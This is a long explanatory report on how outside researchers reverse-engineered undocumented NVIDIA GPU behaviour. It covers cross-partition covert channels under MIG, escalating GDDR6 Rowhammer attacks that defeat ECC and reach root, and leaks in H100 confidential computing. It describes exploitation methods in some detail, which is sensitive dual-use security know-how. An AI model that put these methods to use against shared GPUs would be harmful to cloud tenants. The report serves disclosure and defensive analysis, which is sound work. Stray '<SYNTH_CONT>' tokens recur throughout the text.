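Disassembling a GPU program shows which instructions NVIDIA's compiler chooses and which control codes it attaches to them, but not how the hardware would handle a combination the compiler never produces. To find out, researchers have to edit the program and run it. When Huerta and Cruz set the waiting time in a control code too low, the program gave wrong results. The hardware evidently doesn't check the waiting time and relies on the compiler to set it correctly.

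Researchers can change NVIDIA's open driver code as well as read it. In *Not so Refreshing*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added code to the driver to log physical addresses, which helped them work out which addresses share a memory bank. They also found that the driver allocates physical memory in order, in 2 MB pieces. This method does not extend to the firmware, and it requires administrator rights on the machine, which someone renting a single MIG partition would not normally have.

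Driver code also helped Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023) carry out what they believe was the first attack on MIG through the GPU's microarchitecture. In *TunneLs for Bootlegging*, they studied translation lookaside buffers (TLBs), small caches of recent address translations that save the GPU from consulting its page tables every time. According to NVIDIA's documents, each MIG partition has its own isolated path through the entire memory system. The documents covered caches, memory controllers and buses in detail, but NVIDIA had disclosed nothing about the TLBs.

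The team wanted to borrow a method from research on CPUs. The researcher loads a translation into the TLB, changes the page table entry it came from, runs a test, and then checks whether the processor still uses the old translation. If it uses the new one instead, the test has pushed the old one out of the TLB.

CPU makers document their page tables, so CPU researchers can start almost at once. Zhang and colleagues first had to recover the format of the GPU's page tables. The only public document they found covered Pascal, an older generation. They worked out the rest by reading the open-source code in NVIDIA's official driver, then searched a copy of the GPU's memory for matching tables. They also had to find a way to change a table entry while a program was running on the GPU.

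To test how the GPU fetches instructions, the team also needed to create a page of code and jump to it. CUDA provides no way to do this, so they worked out how NVIDIA encodes a branch instruction and built the pages themselves.

After this work, the researchers found that the TLB has three levels and that all the GPU's multiprocessors share the last one, even when MIG is on. Two programs in different partitions could therefore use it as a covert channel. On a commercial cloud, the channel carried up to 31,000 bits per second with about 99.8% accuracy. It still carried more than 25,000 bits per second while the tenants trained neural networks.

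Zhang and colleagues reported the flaw to NVIDIA in October 2022. NVIDIA replied that it had opened a ticket for its development team, and the published paper mentions no further update.

### Patents and the counters in the GH200

A company can claim several versions of an idea in a patent without saying which one it built, so patents are most useful as a list of possibilities to test.

In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) used patents in this way to study NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a CPU and a Hopper GPU in one module. The GPU can read the CPU's memory directly, but data it uses often is better kept in its own memory. Hardware counters therefore track how often the GPU accesses each region of the CPU's memory. When a counter reaches a threshold (256 by default), the hardware notifies the driver, which moves the page (a 64 KB block) to the GPU's memory, a process called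 page migration.

The researchers learned from the patents that such counters may form a limited pool. The hardware would assign each counter to a range of addresses and reuse it for another range when the pool ran out. The patents did not specify whether the addresses were virtual or physical. The researchers also did not know how many counters the GH200 has, or whether MIG partitions share them.

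In their experiment, a program first accessed one target page 254 times, two short of the threshold. It then accessed other pages, each fewer than 256 times, so that they needed counters too. Finally, it accessed the target page twice more. If the page migrated, its counter had kept the earlier count. If it didn't, the hardware had given the counter to another page and the count had restarted from zero.

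The pool ran out after accesses to about 360 to 380 other pages. The researchers then split the job between two programs in separate MIG partitions. The first brought its page close to the threshold and waited while the second accessed its own pages. The pool ran out in the same range. The second program could not have reset the first program's count if each partition had its own counters, so the partitions must share one pool.

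The pool turned out to hold 256 counters, not 360 to 380. To measure its size, the researchers had to use the same physical page repeatedly, but a page that migrates and comes back gets a new physical address. They changed the open driver so that it kept the old address free for the page's return. They then found that the counters are arranged in eight sets of 32, and that each counter covers 2 MB of physical memory, enough for 32 pages. Pages that shared a counter had distorted the first measurement, and the sets probably also made it too high. The other pages probably fell into the eight sets more or less at random, so it took more than 256 of them to be reasonably sure of filling the set that contained the target's counter.

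The patents had suggested that the hardware might reuse the least recently used counter, but the GH200 does this only when no counter is below 7. Otherwise, it reuses the counter with the lowest value.

The shared counters gave the researchers a covert channel between partitions. The sender either evicts the receiver's counter or leaves it alone, and the receiver checks whether its page migrates. The channel carried about 8,500 bits per second with a 1.5% error rate, or 15,500 with an error rate of about 5% when it used two sets of counters.

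A spy program could also tell 10 GPU workloads apart with 94% accuracy by watching the counters. This worked only for workloads that keep data in the CPU's ordinary memory, and the researchers had modified the victims' programs to do this.

They found a second leak in the driver, which all the partitions on a GH200 share. The driver takes longer to migrate a page when other tenants keep it busy, and a spy can measure the delay. The researchers used these delays to identify which of 20 language models a victim was running, with up to 94% accuracy. Accuracy dropped to 72% when they trained their classifier on measurements from one provider's GH200 and tested it on another's. They also used the delays to create a covert channel of about 8,100 bits per second, but it worked in only about half of the runs.

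NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but does not consider them a security issue, saying that the leak is coarse-grained and that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink, its high-speed connection between chips. Nazaraliyev and colleagues replied that their attack does not need a shared NVLink. The attack assumes that a cloud company gives each tenant a MIG partition and a container, and that the tenants share one driver. They describe this setup as the strongest separation available on the GH200, because NVIDIA's virtual-machine alternative does not support the GH200's Arm processor.

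### What one sentence would have saved

NVIDIA could have made the cross-partition experiment unnecessary with one sentence in its MIG guide saying that all partitions share the access counters. A second sentence, giving the number of counters and the range each one covers, would have saved much of the work with the modified driver. The researchers used that driver to collect about 4,700 addresses in eight groups, then searched by brute force for the rule that assigns addresses to sets.

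Even with these sentences, someone would still have had to measure how fast the counters leak and what a spy can learn from them. Customers need those measurements to judge their risk, but the researchers could make them only after reconstructing the description of a component that NVIDIA's engineers had designed.

Documentation also has to be correct to help researchers. Before 2023, NVIDIA had published a statement about isolation in the memory system that the shared TLB contradicted. Wang and colleagues found a smaller discrepancy on the H20. NVIDIA's documents list 256 KiB of combined L1 cache and shared memory per multiprocessor, but the researchers could fill only 249 KiB. They suspect the remaining 7 KiB is a buffer for incoming data.

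Researchers would want to test what NVIDIA published, but testing a specific claim usually takes much less work than discovering that a component exists and then working out what to ask about it.

### Models from 2006

Missing documentation also affects people who never attack a GPU. Anyone outside NVIDIA who wants to test a change to the chip, such as a new defence against cache leaks, generally has to use a simulator. According to Huerta and Cruz, most academic research on GPU design still relied on a model of the processor core based on Tesla, an NVIDIA design from 2006. Tesla lacks parts that modern cores have, and some of the parts they share now work differently.

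The Catalan group rebuilt the core in Accel-Sim, a widely used academic simulator, from what they had learned through reverse engineering. They then compared its predictions of how long programs take with the times on a real RTX A6000. Over 143 benchmarks, the errors changed as follows:

| Error in predicted running time | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 32.22% | 13.98% |
| 90th percentile | 82.64% | 31.47% |
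| Worst case | 543% | Under 62% |

The average error fell by more than half, a drop of 18.24 percentage points that the paper writes as "18.24%". The improvement was smaller on the other cards. On an RTX 2080 Ti, from the earlier Turing generation, the average error fell from 26.67% to 19.73%.

Wang and colleagues measured how much NVIDIA's documents and reverse engineering each improved a simulator's accuracy. Using the Catalan group's simulator, roughly adapted to the H20, they got an average error of 36.83% over 53 workloads. Entering the memory sizes and speeds that NVIDIA publishes reduced the error to 27.58%, and then adding the cache details they had reverse-engineered reduced it to 20.04%.

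On the H20, the undocumented details of the memory system improved accuracy by about 7.5 percentage points, slightly less than the 9 points gained from the published figures. The benefit was smaller on the A800, an Ampere data-centre GPU, where the undocumented details reduced the error only from 32.5% to 28.0%.

These errors in predicting speed are a poor guide to how much the same gaps hinder security research. Including the constant caches, which hold values that don't change while a program runs, improved the H20 model by only about half a percentage point, but a cache that hardly affects speed may still leak data if two tenants share it.

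### Time, machines and repetition

None of these teams appears to have published an estimate of how long the reverse engineering took. The papers have between three and seven authors each, which is a very rough guide to the effort, but nobody outside the groups knows how they divided their time between reconstruction and the attacks or simulators that followed.

The time between a product and a finding about it also gives a rough idea of how long missing documentation delays researchers. NVIDIA described MIG in a 2020 paper on the A100, and Zhang and colleagues reported the shared TLB in October 2022. Some of those two years may have passed before anyone looked.

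More is known about the cost of equipment. For *PAGE404*, the research testbed CloudLab provided GH200 machines, and the cloud company Lambda gave $5,000 in credits. A university group could probably find that much money, but it also needs full control of a machine to modify the driver. Nazaraliyev and colleagues used four graphics cards with memory from three manufacturers for their earlier study of GPU memory, because manufacturers protect against Rowhammer differently, in ways that "need to be reverse engineered for each GPU system".

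Researchers repeat microbenchmark studies as new architectures appear. *Characterizing Warp Divergence from Pascal to Blackwell* (2026) cites separate studies of Volta (2018), Turing (2019), Ampere (2022), Hopper (2024) and Blackwell (2025). Simulators also tend to lag behind the hardware. *Microbenchmark-Driven Analytical Performance Modeling Across Modern GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that Accel-Sim needs files describing each architecture, and that these often don't exist for the newest accelerators. According to *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025), nobody outside NVIDIA knew enough about Blackwell's new tensor memory and decompression engine at the end of 2025 to simulate them accurately.

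Findings from one chip may not hold for another, even within a generation. A team without access to a data-centre GPU may have to study a gaming card, as in *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025), which examined an RTX 5080. The TLB study found that the two kinds of card differ within Ampere. The last level of the TLB is a single structure on the gaming cards but has two slices, each with an extra buffer, on the A30 and A100, the Ampere chips in the study that support MIG. The second-level TLB also changed between generations, from one per multiprocessor on Turing to one shared by a whole cluster of multiprocessors on Ampere.

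Mistakes can also last for years because researchers have no official description to check their results against. Earlier studies of Volta and Turing reported an L1 cache with four sets and seemingly random evictions. Wang and colleagues now think the four sets were really slices, and that the evictions looked random because a full slice makes room by removing data from a different set.

Wang and colleagues measured 31 cycles for an L1 hit on the H20, while earlier benchmark programs had given 38 or 41. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that a previous team had got the rule for choosing a TLB set wrong. A researcher who based a leak test on the wrong rule could easily have missed a leak and concluded that the hardware was safe.

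### The case that the barrier is low

Still, these teams got what they needed without NVIDIA's documents, using only software on chips that anyone with a moderate budget can buy or rent. If small university groups can do this, defenders can overcome the lack of documentation, and so can attackers with similar skills.

The work is also getting easier. Wang and colleagues automated their whole process, so that a user names the type of GPU and the software runs the tests, interprets the results and sets up the simulator. They ran it on four GPUs from three generations and found much the same organisation in each, with different sizes. This suggests that findings carry over between GPUs better than the TLB study implies, at least for data caches. The process still depends on a volunteer-built SASS assembler, which they had to extend before it worked on Hopper. Language models can also do some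 of the programming. The newsletter SemiAnalysis had Claude write a tool that identifies which multiprocessors belong to the same cluster.

Some leaks take little reverse engineering to find. In *Veiled Pathways*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues used NVIDIA's monitoring library, which any user can call, to track memory clock speed and video encoder activity. Both revealed what other programs on the same GPU were doing. They also built a covert channel between MIG partitions through the shared connection to the CPU. Even so, they blame the shortage of public documentation for the lack of thorough research into leaks on NVIDIA GPUs.

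These teams' success is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers rarely publish papers about components they failed to understand. Even these teams left some behavior unexplained. Huerta and Cruz had no reliable way to test how the scheduler treats warps from different thread blocks, the groups into which programmers divide their threads. Wang and colleagues could not work out the eviction policy of the cache that holds both instructions and constants.

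The teams also found MIG's shared parts one at a time. Zhang and colleagues reported the TLB in 2022, and Miao and colleagues reported the connection to the CPU in February 2024. The access counters followed in 2026. *PAGE404* also cites two other 2026 papers on leaks between partitions, one through the cache and one through page-fault handling. NVIDIA could have listed the shared parts when it launched MIG. Outside researchers have spent years assembling such a list and cannot know whether it is complete.

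## How undocumented memory behaviour hid the scale of GPU Rowhammer

Missing documentation can also make a known flaw look smaller than it is. In July 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto published the first Rowhammer attack on the memory of a separate graphics card. It flipped eight bits. By August 2026, the same group was flipping more than 57,000 bits in an equally small part of the same model's memory, because they had worked out much more about how the card behaves.

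Critics of secrecy predict this kind of underestimate, but the case is complicated because the flaw is in the memory chips themselves, and the details that revealed its scale also made the attacks stronger.

### Refresh, decoys and error correction

DRAM cells leak charge, so the memory controller has to refresh every row regularly. On the RTX A6000, an NVIDIA workstation card with GDDR6 graphics memory, the controller sends a refresh command every 1.4 microseconds and refreshes the whole memory in about 23 milliseconds. A Rowhammer attacker has to activate a row thousands of times before the controller restores the charge in the neighbouring rows.

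Memory makers have added a defence called Target Row Refresh (TRR), which monitors for rows that a program activates unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. TRR can track only a limited number of rows, and researchers attacking CPUs learned years ago to hide the row used in the attack among decoys. Each decoy activation leaves one fewer for that row, so an attacker gains a lot from knowing exactly how and when TRR selects rows, which memory makers keep secret.

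ECC can repair some of the flips that get past TRR. On the A6000, it corrects one flipped bit in a small block of data and detects two, but can mishandle three. It uses about 6% of the memory and slows AI programs by 3 to 10%, so many systems run without it.

### Eight flips on one card

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) first had to find out which addresses lie in which rows, because NVIDIA does not publish the mapping. They did this by timing reads from pairs of addresses. A bank can have only one row open at a time, so reading from two rows of the same bank takes longer than reading from two different banks. At first they could not separate the two cases, because some of the memory chips are slower to reach than others. When they compared only addresses with similar response times, the difference became clear, and they could list the rows of a bank in about four hours.

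GPU memory also takes about four times as long to respond as CPU memory. A simple program modelled on CPU attacks managed around 100,000 activations in 32 milliseconds, or fewer than 7,000 for each of 16 rows. The most sensitive cell the team found needed about 12,300, so someone who had tried only this program would have concluded that the card was immune. Running many threads in parallel raised the total to about 620,000.

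They then tested four of the card's 384 banks for about 30 hours each and found eight bit flips. They found none on a data-centre A100 or a laptop RTX 3080. Still, a single flip in the right bit of a stored weight cut the average accuracy of five image-recognition models from 71% to less than 1%.

Lin and colleagues did not claim that the other two GPUs were safe, and they left attacks on cards with ECC enabled to future work. But all eight flips were single-bit errors, which ECC corrects, and they wrote that ECC "can effectively mitigate our attacks at reasonable costs". They reported the flaw to NVIDIA on 15 January 2025. In July, NVIDIA advised customers using products from the Volta to Blackwell generations to make sure that ECC was on, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*.

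### Rows out of order

Each of those eight flips came from hammering on one side of the affected row, although hammering both sides works much better on CPUs. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues set out to hammer both sides on a GPU, but they didn't know which rows were physically next to each other.

The researchers hammered the rows around six very sensitive cells, one row at a time. Each cell flipped only when one of two particular rows was hammered. Those two rows always had consecutive numbers, but the number of the cell's own row was up to seven places away. The numbering evidently doesn't follow the physical order of the rows.

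When the team hammered both neighbouring rows, they got fewer bit flips than when they hammered only one. They suspected that this gave TRR twice as many chances to detect the hammering. They then varied when in each refresh interval the program activated the two rows, and found that TRR seemed to sample only part of the interval. This was hard to exploit because the GPU's scheduler runs warps in an unpredictable order, so the team settled for controlling the timing of the one warp that mattered.

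On the researchers' own A6000, the code from *GPUHammer* flipped 11 bits in four banks, while the new method flipped 379. They also tested 25 cards, a much larger sample than any published before. Sixteen of the 17 A6000s had flips, but none of the eight cards from the newer Ada generation did. The 16 vulnerable cards averaged 1,032 flips per gigabyte with the new method, compared with 44 with the older one. Both methods ran on the same cards, so weaker memory can't explain the increase.

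The paper reports 94.75 flips per bank from a scan of four banks on a single card. It also reports 129 flips per bank, which matches the average of the 16 cards, given that an A6000 has eight banks per gigabyte.

Hu and colleagues wrote that the earlier low count had led to "conclusions that GDDR memory is highly resistant to Rowhammer", but did not name anyone who had drawn them. In their own tests, activating the important rows more often made TRR more likely to detect them, so they mistakenly concluded that it was best to activate those rows sparingly.

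### One flip is enough

Even a small number of flips can be dangerous. Two other papers from 2026 showed that one could be enough if it hit a page table. The GPU keeps these tables in its own memory. By changing an entry, a program can redirect one of its addresses to memory that belongs to someone else.

NVIDIA has hardly documented where its driver puts page tables, so *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) modified the open-source driver to record their locations. At first, the driver keeps page tables in a region well away from users' data, which would block the attack. But an attacker can fill that region on purpose, and the driver then takes space for new tables from the same pool as ordinary data.

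With only 5.6 bit flips per bank on an A6000, the researchers gained access to all of the GPU's memory and stole secret keys from NVIDIA's cryptography library. They then corrupted data that the driver on the CPU trusted, which gave them root, or full administrator control of the computer. The attack worked even with the IOMMU enabled, which restricts the parts of the CPU's memory a device can reach. They reported it to NVIDIA on 11 November 2025, and NVIDIA replied that it might update its Rowhammer notice.

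Hu and colleagues also attacked page tables. They relied on another group's tool to find the tables, and its errors misdirected their work for several weeks, which is one of the few published figures for time lost to missing documentation.

In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues attacked a higher level of the page tables. They had to find where the driver had placed their data in physical memory, a location that varies with the driver, the operating system and the CPU. They identified each page by how its addresses map to the L2 cache, using Invalidate+Compare, a cache attack developed by Zhang, Cai and colleagues that needs no clock. They flipped 1,171 bits on an RTX 3060, a common gaming card, and 202 on an A6000, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026).

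*GeForge* and *GDDRHammer* could reach the CPU's memory only with the IOMMU off. All attacks up to this point needed ECC to be off, so following NVIDIA's July 2025 advice to turn it on still stopped them.

### An attack that the hardware flattened

In *GeForge*, Wan and colleagues presented their hammering pattern as an improvement because it activated the important rows more often than the decoys. On CPUs, uneven patterns like this produce far more flips. But on the A6000, *GeForge* got 2.2 flips per bank, hardly more than the 2.0 in *GPUHammer*. Most of the difference between *GeForge*'s total of 202 flips and *GPUHammer*'s eight seems to come from testing more of the card.

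*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) offered an explanation. GPUs save time by merging requests for nearby data. NVIDIA documents how this works at the L1 cache, but says little about the L2 cache or the memory controller. The researchers found that a round of requests to nine different rows took 484 nanoseconds, but only 469 when a warp requested one of the rows more than once. The hardware had apparently merged the repeated requests into one activation.

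*GeForge* repeats its requests in this way. If the memory controller merged them, the uneven pattern reached the memory as a roughly even one, with no indication from the GPU. Lin and colleagues infer from their timings and the low flip count that this is likely, though not certain. If they are right, the hardware cancelled an improvement that a team of specialists had published.

They found a way to send repeated requests that the hardware did not merge, but this alone increased the number of flips by only about half. They also needed to know how often TRR acts, which earlier attacks had assumed was at every refresh command. The researchers took a bit they already knew how to flip and tried to flip it again with patterns of different lengths. Most of the lengths that worked reliably were divisors of 72, which suggests that TRR acts only about once in 72 refresh intervals. Longer patterns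 could therefore fit in 6.6 times as many activations of the important row as in *GPUHammer*. Activating that row sparingly, as *GDDRHammer* recommended, was best only for short patterns.

The group tested four banks on each of four Ampere cards with ECC off, using both the 2025 method and the new one:

| Card | Flips, 2025 method | Flips, new method | Increase | New method, flips per GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
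| RTX A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 2,602× | 114,488 |
| RTX A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 143× | 377,552 |
| RTX A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 987× | 75,024 |
| RTX A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | 791× | 72,768 |

The paper's headline claim of up to 23,500 times more flips compares the A5000 with the 2025 result for the A6000. On the same card, the increase is 143 to 2,602 times. This brings GPUs close to the worst published result for CPU memory, about 550,000 flips per gigabyte. The time needed to get root on the A6000 fell from 21.9 hours to 1.1 minutes.

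The early underestimate came from both secrecy and testing too few cards. On the A5000, the 2025 method was enough to flip 658 bits and gain root access in under seven minutes. If the first tests had included that card, GPU Rowhammer would have looked serious from the beginning, without any new documentation.

### Why ECC looked sufficient

ECC fails when two or more flips land in the same block of data, which on these cards is 16 bytes. A bank on the A6000 holds 128 MB, or about 8.4 million blocks. Suppose that F flips fall at random among B blocks. They form F(F − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair has a chance of 1/B of sharing a block, so

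expected double flips per bank ≈ F(F − 1) / 2B.

The number of double flips therefore grows with the square of the number of flips. Applying the formula to four banks of an A6000 gives these results:

| Attack | Flips per bank | Expected double flips in four banks |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 2.0 | 0.0000005 |
| GeForge | 2.2 | 0.0000006 |
| GPUBreach | 5.6 | 0.000006 |
| GDDRHammer | 94.8 | 0.002 |
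| GPUThor | 14,311 | 49 |

Lin and colleagues counted 53 double flips in those four banks, so the random model works well. Anyone who had done this calculation in 2025 would have found ECC more than adequate, because the flip count available then was too low by a factor of several thousand.

Across the four cards, the researchers counted 387 double flips and two triple flips. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the double flips and both triple flips. The tests ran with ECC off, so these are errors ECC would have had to handle.

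The group could test only the A6000 with ECC on, which was in their own laboratory. They rented the other three cards, and the cloud provider did not let them switch ECC on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reported that the attack leads to root on all four cards with ECC on, which is more than the paper demonstrated.

NVIDIA doesn't disclose its ECC algorithm either, and the GPU doesn't report which bits it has corrected. But the researchers noticed that a program took 7.6 milliseconds instead of 4.5 when the GPU corrected an error. They used this delay to detect corrections, then changed individual bits in the data to find which ones had flipped.

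Rowhammer caused 94 errors in four banks of the A6000 that ECC detected but could not correct, roughly one per hour. Each such error stops every program on the GPU until someone resets it, so an attacker can keep a shared card out of service. This follows from how this kind of ECC works, but the delay before the programs stop was a surprise. For up to 10 milliseconds, they can still use the corrupted data, which was long enough to get root on a machine with its IOMMU off. Customers who read that ECC "detects" double errors would reasonably have assumed that detection protected them.

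The researchers also found one triple error. The GPU mistook it for a single flip, tried to correct it by flipping a fourth bit, and kept running. They used this error to get root with both ECC and the IOMMU on. Finding suitable bits took about four days, and the attack itself then took less than two minutes. One triple error on one card proves that the attack is possible, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many other cards have such an error.

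Some experts had never trusted ECC. Researchers had defeated it on several generations of CPU memory, and Hu and colleagues had called it a stopgap before anyone broke it on a GPU. Experts could therefore foresee that ECC might fail, but the missing details hid how close it was to failing.

The Toronto group told NVIDIA about the new attack on 29 April 2026, and NVIDIA asked them to keep it secret until 25 August. The Next Web reported that NVIDIA published its notice on 21 August. According to OSG (2026), a consortium that runs shared computing for research, the attack has no CVE entry, so anyone who judged these cards only by their CVE entries would miss it.

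### Did the secrecy help anyone?

Defenders of secrecy can point out that the flaw is in the DRAM, which NVIDIA doesn't make, and that a manual would not have removed it. Samsung made the memory on every card in the *GDDRHammer* study and on the Toronto group's A6000. The physical order of the rows and the workings of TRR are the memory maker's secrets, and NVIDIA may not be free to publish them or may not fully know them.

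The other missing details are NVIDIA's: the address mapping, the merging of requests, the placement of page tables, the ECC algorithm and the 10-millisecond delay. *GPUThor* needed details from both companies, so full disclosure by NVIDIA would have shortened the work but not supplied everything it required.

Secrecy also seems to have delayed an attack that defeats ECC. That attack was published about 13 months after NVIDIA advised customers to switch on ECC, and until then customers who followed the advice were protected against every published attack. The merging rules and the timing of TRR would have been as useful to attackers as to defenders. If they had been public in 2025, someone could probably have built the stronger attack much sooner, since researchers had described uneven hammering on CPUs in 2022.

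The effect of the delay depends on how people used the time. Nobody can repair the memory in cards already sold. According to The Next Web, NVIDIA still recommended ECC in August 2026, now together with the IOMMU, monitoring of error reports and limits on untrusted programs. Customers could have taken all these steps a year earlier, but the published flip counts gave them little reason to. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers offering cards with ECC off by default. They attributed this to ECC's overhead, and noted that users with a card to themselves had seen no attack that threatened them.

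The delay protected customers only if no one else had privately worked out the same details. TechSpot reported in 2025 that nobody was actively exploiting the flaw, but no one can rule out secret use by a well-funded attacker.

This history is good evidence that missing documentation hid the scale of the flaw. The comparisons on the same cards are hard to explain otherwise, although the researchers' ingenuity deserves some of the credit. The history is much weaker evidence that publishing everything in 2025 would have made users safer. NVIDIA knows how its chips merge requests, so it could have tested its cards with the strongest pattern its engineers could design and told customers how many flips to expect, without publishing the pattern. None of the five papers reports whether it did.

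### What is known about newer memory

The large flip counts come from a few cards with GDDR6 memory. *GPUThor* covers one card of each model and four banks per card. Cards of the same model can differ a lot. The 16 vulnerable A6000s in *GDDRHammer* ranged from 233 to 4,051 flips per gigabyte. The count of 377,552 comes from a single A5000, so it may be far from typical.

Lin and colleagues tried their attack on 1 GB of memory on each of several other GPUs and got no bit flips. These included a laptop RTX 3080, an A10, an RTX 4090, several Ada workstation and data-centre cards, and an A30, which uses stacked HBM2 memory. The A10 uses the same GPU design as the A6000, so a customer can't judge the risk from the chip's generation alone. The researchers could not tell whether these GPUs resist Rowhammer or just have a version of TRR that needs a different attack.

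Researchers have tested HBM2 chips directly on programmable test boards, and Lin and colleagues noted in 2025 that bits in those chips flipped after about 20,000 activations. HBM2 is therefore vulnerable in principle, although nobody has flipped a bit on an A30 or A100. No open test equipment existed for GDDR6, so researchers had to test it through the GPU and all its undocumented behaviour.

Newer GPUs have HBM3 or GDDR7 memory, with error correction built into the memory chips. This can repair single flips before they are visible outside the chip, so a test that finds nothing may mean that no flips occurred or that the chip corrected them. The Next Web reported that the Toronto researchers had found no flips on GDDR7, but their paper lists no GDDR7 card among those tested. None of the five papers reports a flip on HBM3 or GDDR7. In 2025, there were no published reports of flips on the A5000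 either.

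## Whether outsiders can check NVIDIA's confidential computing

NVIDIA sells confidential computing to customers who don't want to trust the owner of the machine they use, such as a hospital that runs an AI model on patient records in a cloud. The H100, from the Hopper generation, was the first GPU to support it. These customers rely less on the cloud company but more on NVIDIA, because much of the protection consists of undocumented hardware and closed firmware.

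### What the design promises

NVIDIA assumes the attacker controls the host, meaning the physical machine and the software that manages it. Such an attacker can read and change traffic on PCIe, the connection between the CPU and the GPU, and can try to install altered GPU firmware. NVIDIA does not promise that the GPU will stay available, since the owner can switch it off. It also does not promise protection against someone who opens the chip package and probes the connections to memory.

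The customer's program runs in a confidential virtual machine. The CPU, from Intel or AMD, encrypts this machine's memory with a key that the host never has. NVIDIA extends the protection to the GPU in five ways:

1. Secure boot makes the GPU's control processors check NVIDIA's signature on firmware before running it. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first and checks the firmware for the GSP.
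2. The driver inside the virtual machine and the GSP agree on a shared secret. On the H100, they derive 44 keys from it for different kinds of traffic.
3. A firewall hides most control registers from the host and blocks access to a protected region, which can cover about 90% of the GPU's memory.
4. For attestation, the GPU signs a report on its firmware and settings. The customer's software compares the report with values that NVIDIA publishes before it lets programs use the GPU.
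5. The driver encrypts data and places it in a staging buffer, a piece of memory that the host can also read. The GPU copies the data into its protected region and decrypts it there.

The GPU stores data unencrypted in its own memory. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the GPU relies on access controls such as the firewall to keep the host out, whereas the CPU also encrypts its memory. A hole in the firewall could therefore expose readable data.

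### Studying a closed design through its open driver

The most detailed outside study of the H100's protection is *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), by Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University. They added logging code to NVIDIA's open kernel-mode driver and recorded the driver's exchanges with the GPU. They also loaded a modified copy of OpenSSL, a public encryption library, to see when NVIDIA's closed CUDA software used a key.

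They compared these observations with NVIDIA's white paper, a conference talk, forum posts and three patents. In one forum thread, *About CE and SEC2*, a user asked how two of the GPU's encryption components work together. The respondent, evidently an NVIDIA employee, referred the user to the white paper and wrote, "Unfortunately, we do not document these further", but offered to try to get more detail added if the user needed it.

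### What the firewall leaves visible

The firewall leaves some registers visible so that the host can still manage the GPU, but NVIDIA has no public document explaining what each of them does. To count them, Gu and colleagues wrote a program that played the part of a malicious host. It read the whole 16 MB register space four bytes at a time, which takes 4,194,304 reads, first in normal mode and then in confidential mode:

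| Result of the read | Normal mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The firewall cut the number of fields with a readable value from about 333,000 to 1,042. Many of the remaining fields may hold harmless data, such as version numbers or temperatures, but an outsider can't confirm this because the open driver code mentions only a few registers.

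The zeros are also ambiguous. A zero can mean that no register exists at that address, that the firewall is hiding one, or that the register contains zero. This hinders attackers, but it equally hinders researchers checking whether the firewall covers everything it should. The scan also tested only reads, and a register that reveals nothing when read could still be dangerous if the host can write to it.

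### Six routes between the CPU and the GPU

Gu and colleagues found six routes by which data crosses the untrusted connection. They looked for leaks on each one and for ways in which the host could interfere:

| Route | What the host can see or change | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | Command headers and positions in the queue | Confirmed leak; the host may be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands |
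| Memory transfers through the GSP | How long a transfer takes | Possible leak of its size, with low risk |
| Memory fault reports | A pointer that moves when a new fault occurs | Low risk |
| Unified memory, which moves pages between CPU and GPU | Queue and completion signals of the channel that sets it up | Confirmed leak; signatures should stop forged commands |
| Erasing freed memory | Erase commands and completion signals | Confirmed leak; the host can tamper with the signals |
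| CUDA programs | Unknown | Unknown |

On the first route, the driver encrypts each command but leaves its header readable. Some commands take up more than one place in the queue, and an attacker can often work out a command's type from how many places it uses. The researchers could decode 1,588 command types because NVIDIA's software development kit contains their encodings.

The host can also change the pointers that mark the next command to read or write. The GSP would still reject a command with altered contents, but it might run genuine commands in the wrong order or skip some. The paper describes this as a possible, partial loss of integrity and does not demonstrate an attack that uses it.

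The timing leak is weaker. The team recorded 4,394 transfers over the lifetime of one virtual machine. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, while transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer, so a host that watches the command queue could tell large transfers from small ones. The fault pointer reveals even less, because memory faults are rare.

In confidential mode, a control processor called SEC2 erases memory that a program has freed. The leak in this process occurs because SEC2 can decrypt data but can't encrypt it, so the signal it sends when it finishes is unprotected. If the host forged that signal, the driver might treat memory as erased before it was, although the researchers did not test this. They did not know why SEC2 lacks encryption and wrote that NVIDIA would have to explain it.

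They also found that the driver creates a key that could encrypt the erase commands but never uses it, and guessed that NVIDIA may start using it in future. Earlier drivers signed erase commands with a key that also served another purpose. Newer ones have a separate key, so NVIDIA is still changing this part of the design.

None of these leaks exposed a customer's data or model weights. In their conference slides, Gu and colleagues wrote that the system "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it". That context can still be useful to a spy. On the GH200, for example, other researchers identified language models from delays in page migration. Gu and colleagues did not try to identify workloads from the H100's leaks, so their study does not show how useful those leaks are.

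The team reported its findings to NVIDIA. It recommended encrypting the exposed headers and signals, and either making transfers take constant time or adding random delays.

### Where the protections held

Several protections worked as NVIDIA intended. The driver and the GSP encrypted the contents of the commands and memory transfers between them, and the GSP encrypted its fault reports. SEC2 checks signatures on the commands that set up unified memory, so a host that redirects SEC2 to forged commands should gain nothing. After setup, unified memory keeps its command queues in the GPU's protected region and encrypts everything that passes through the staging buffer.

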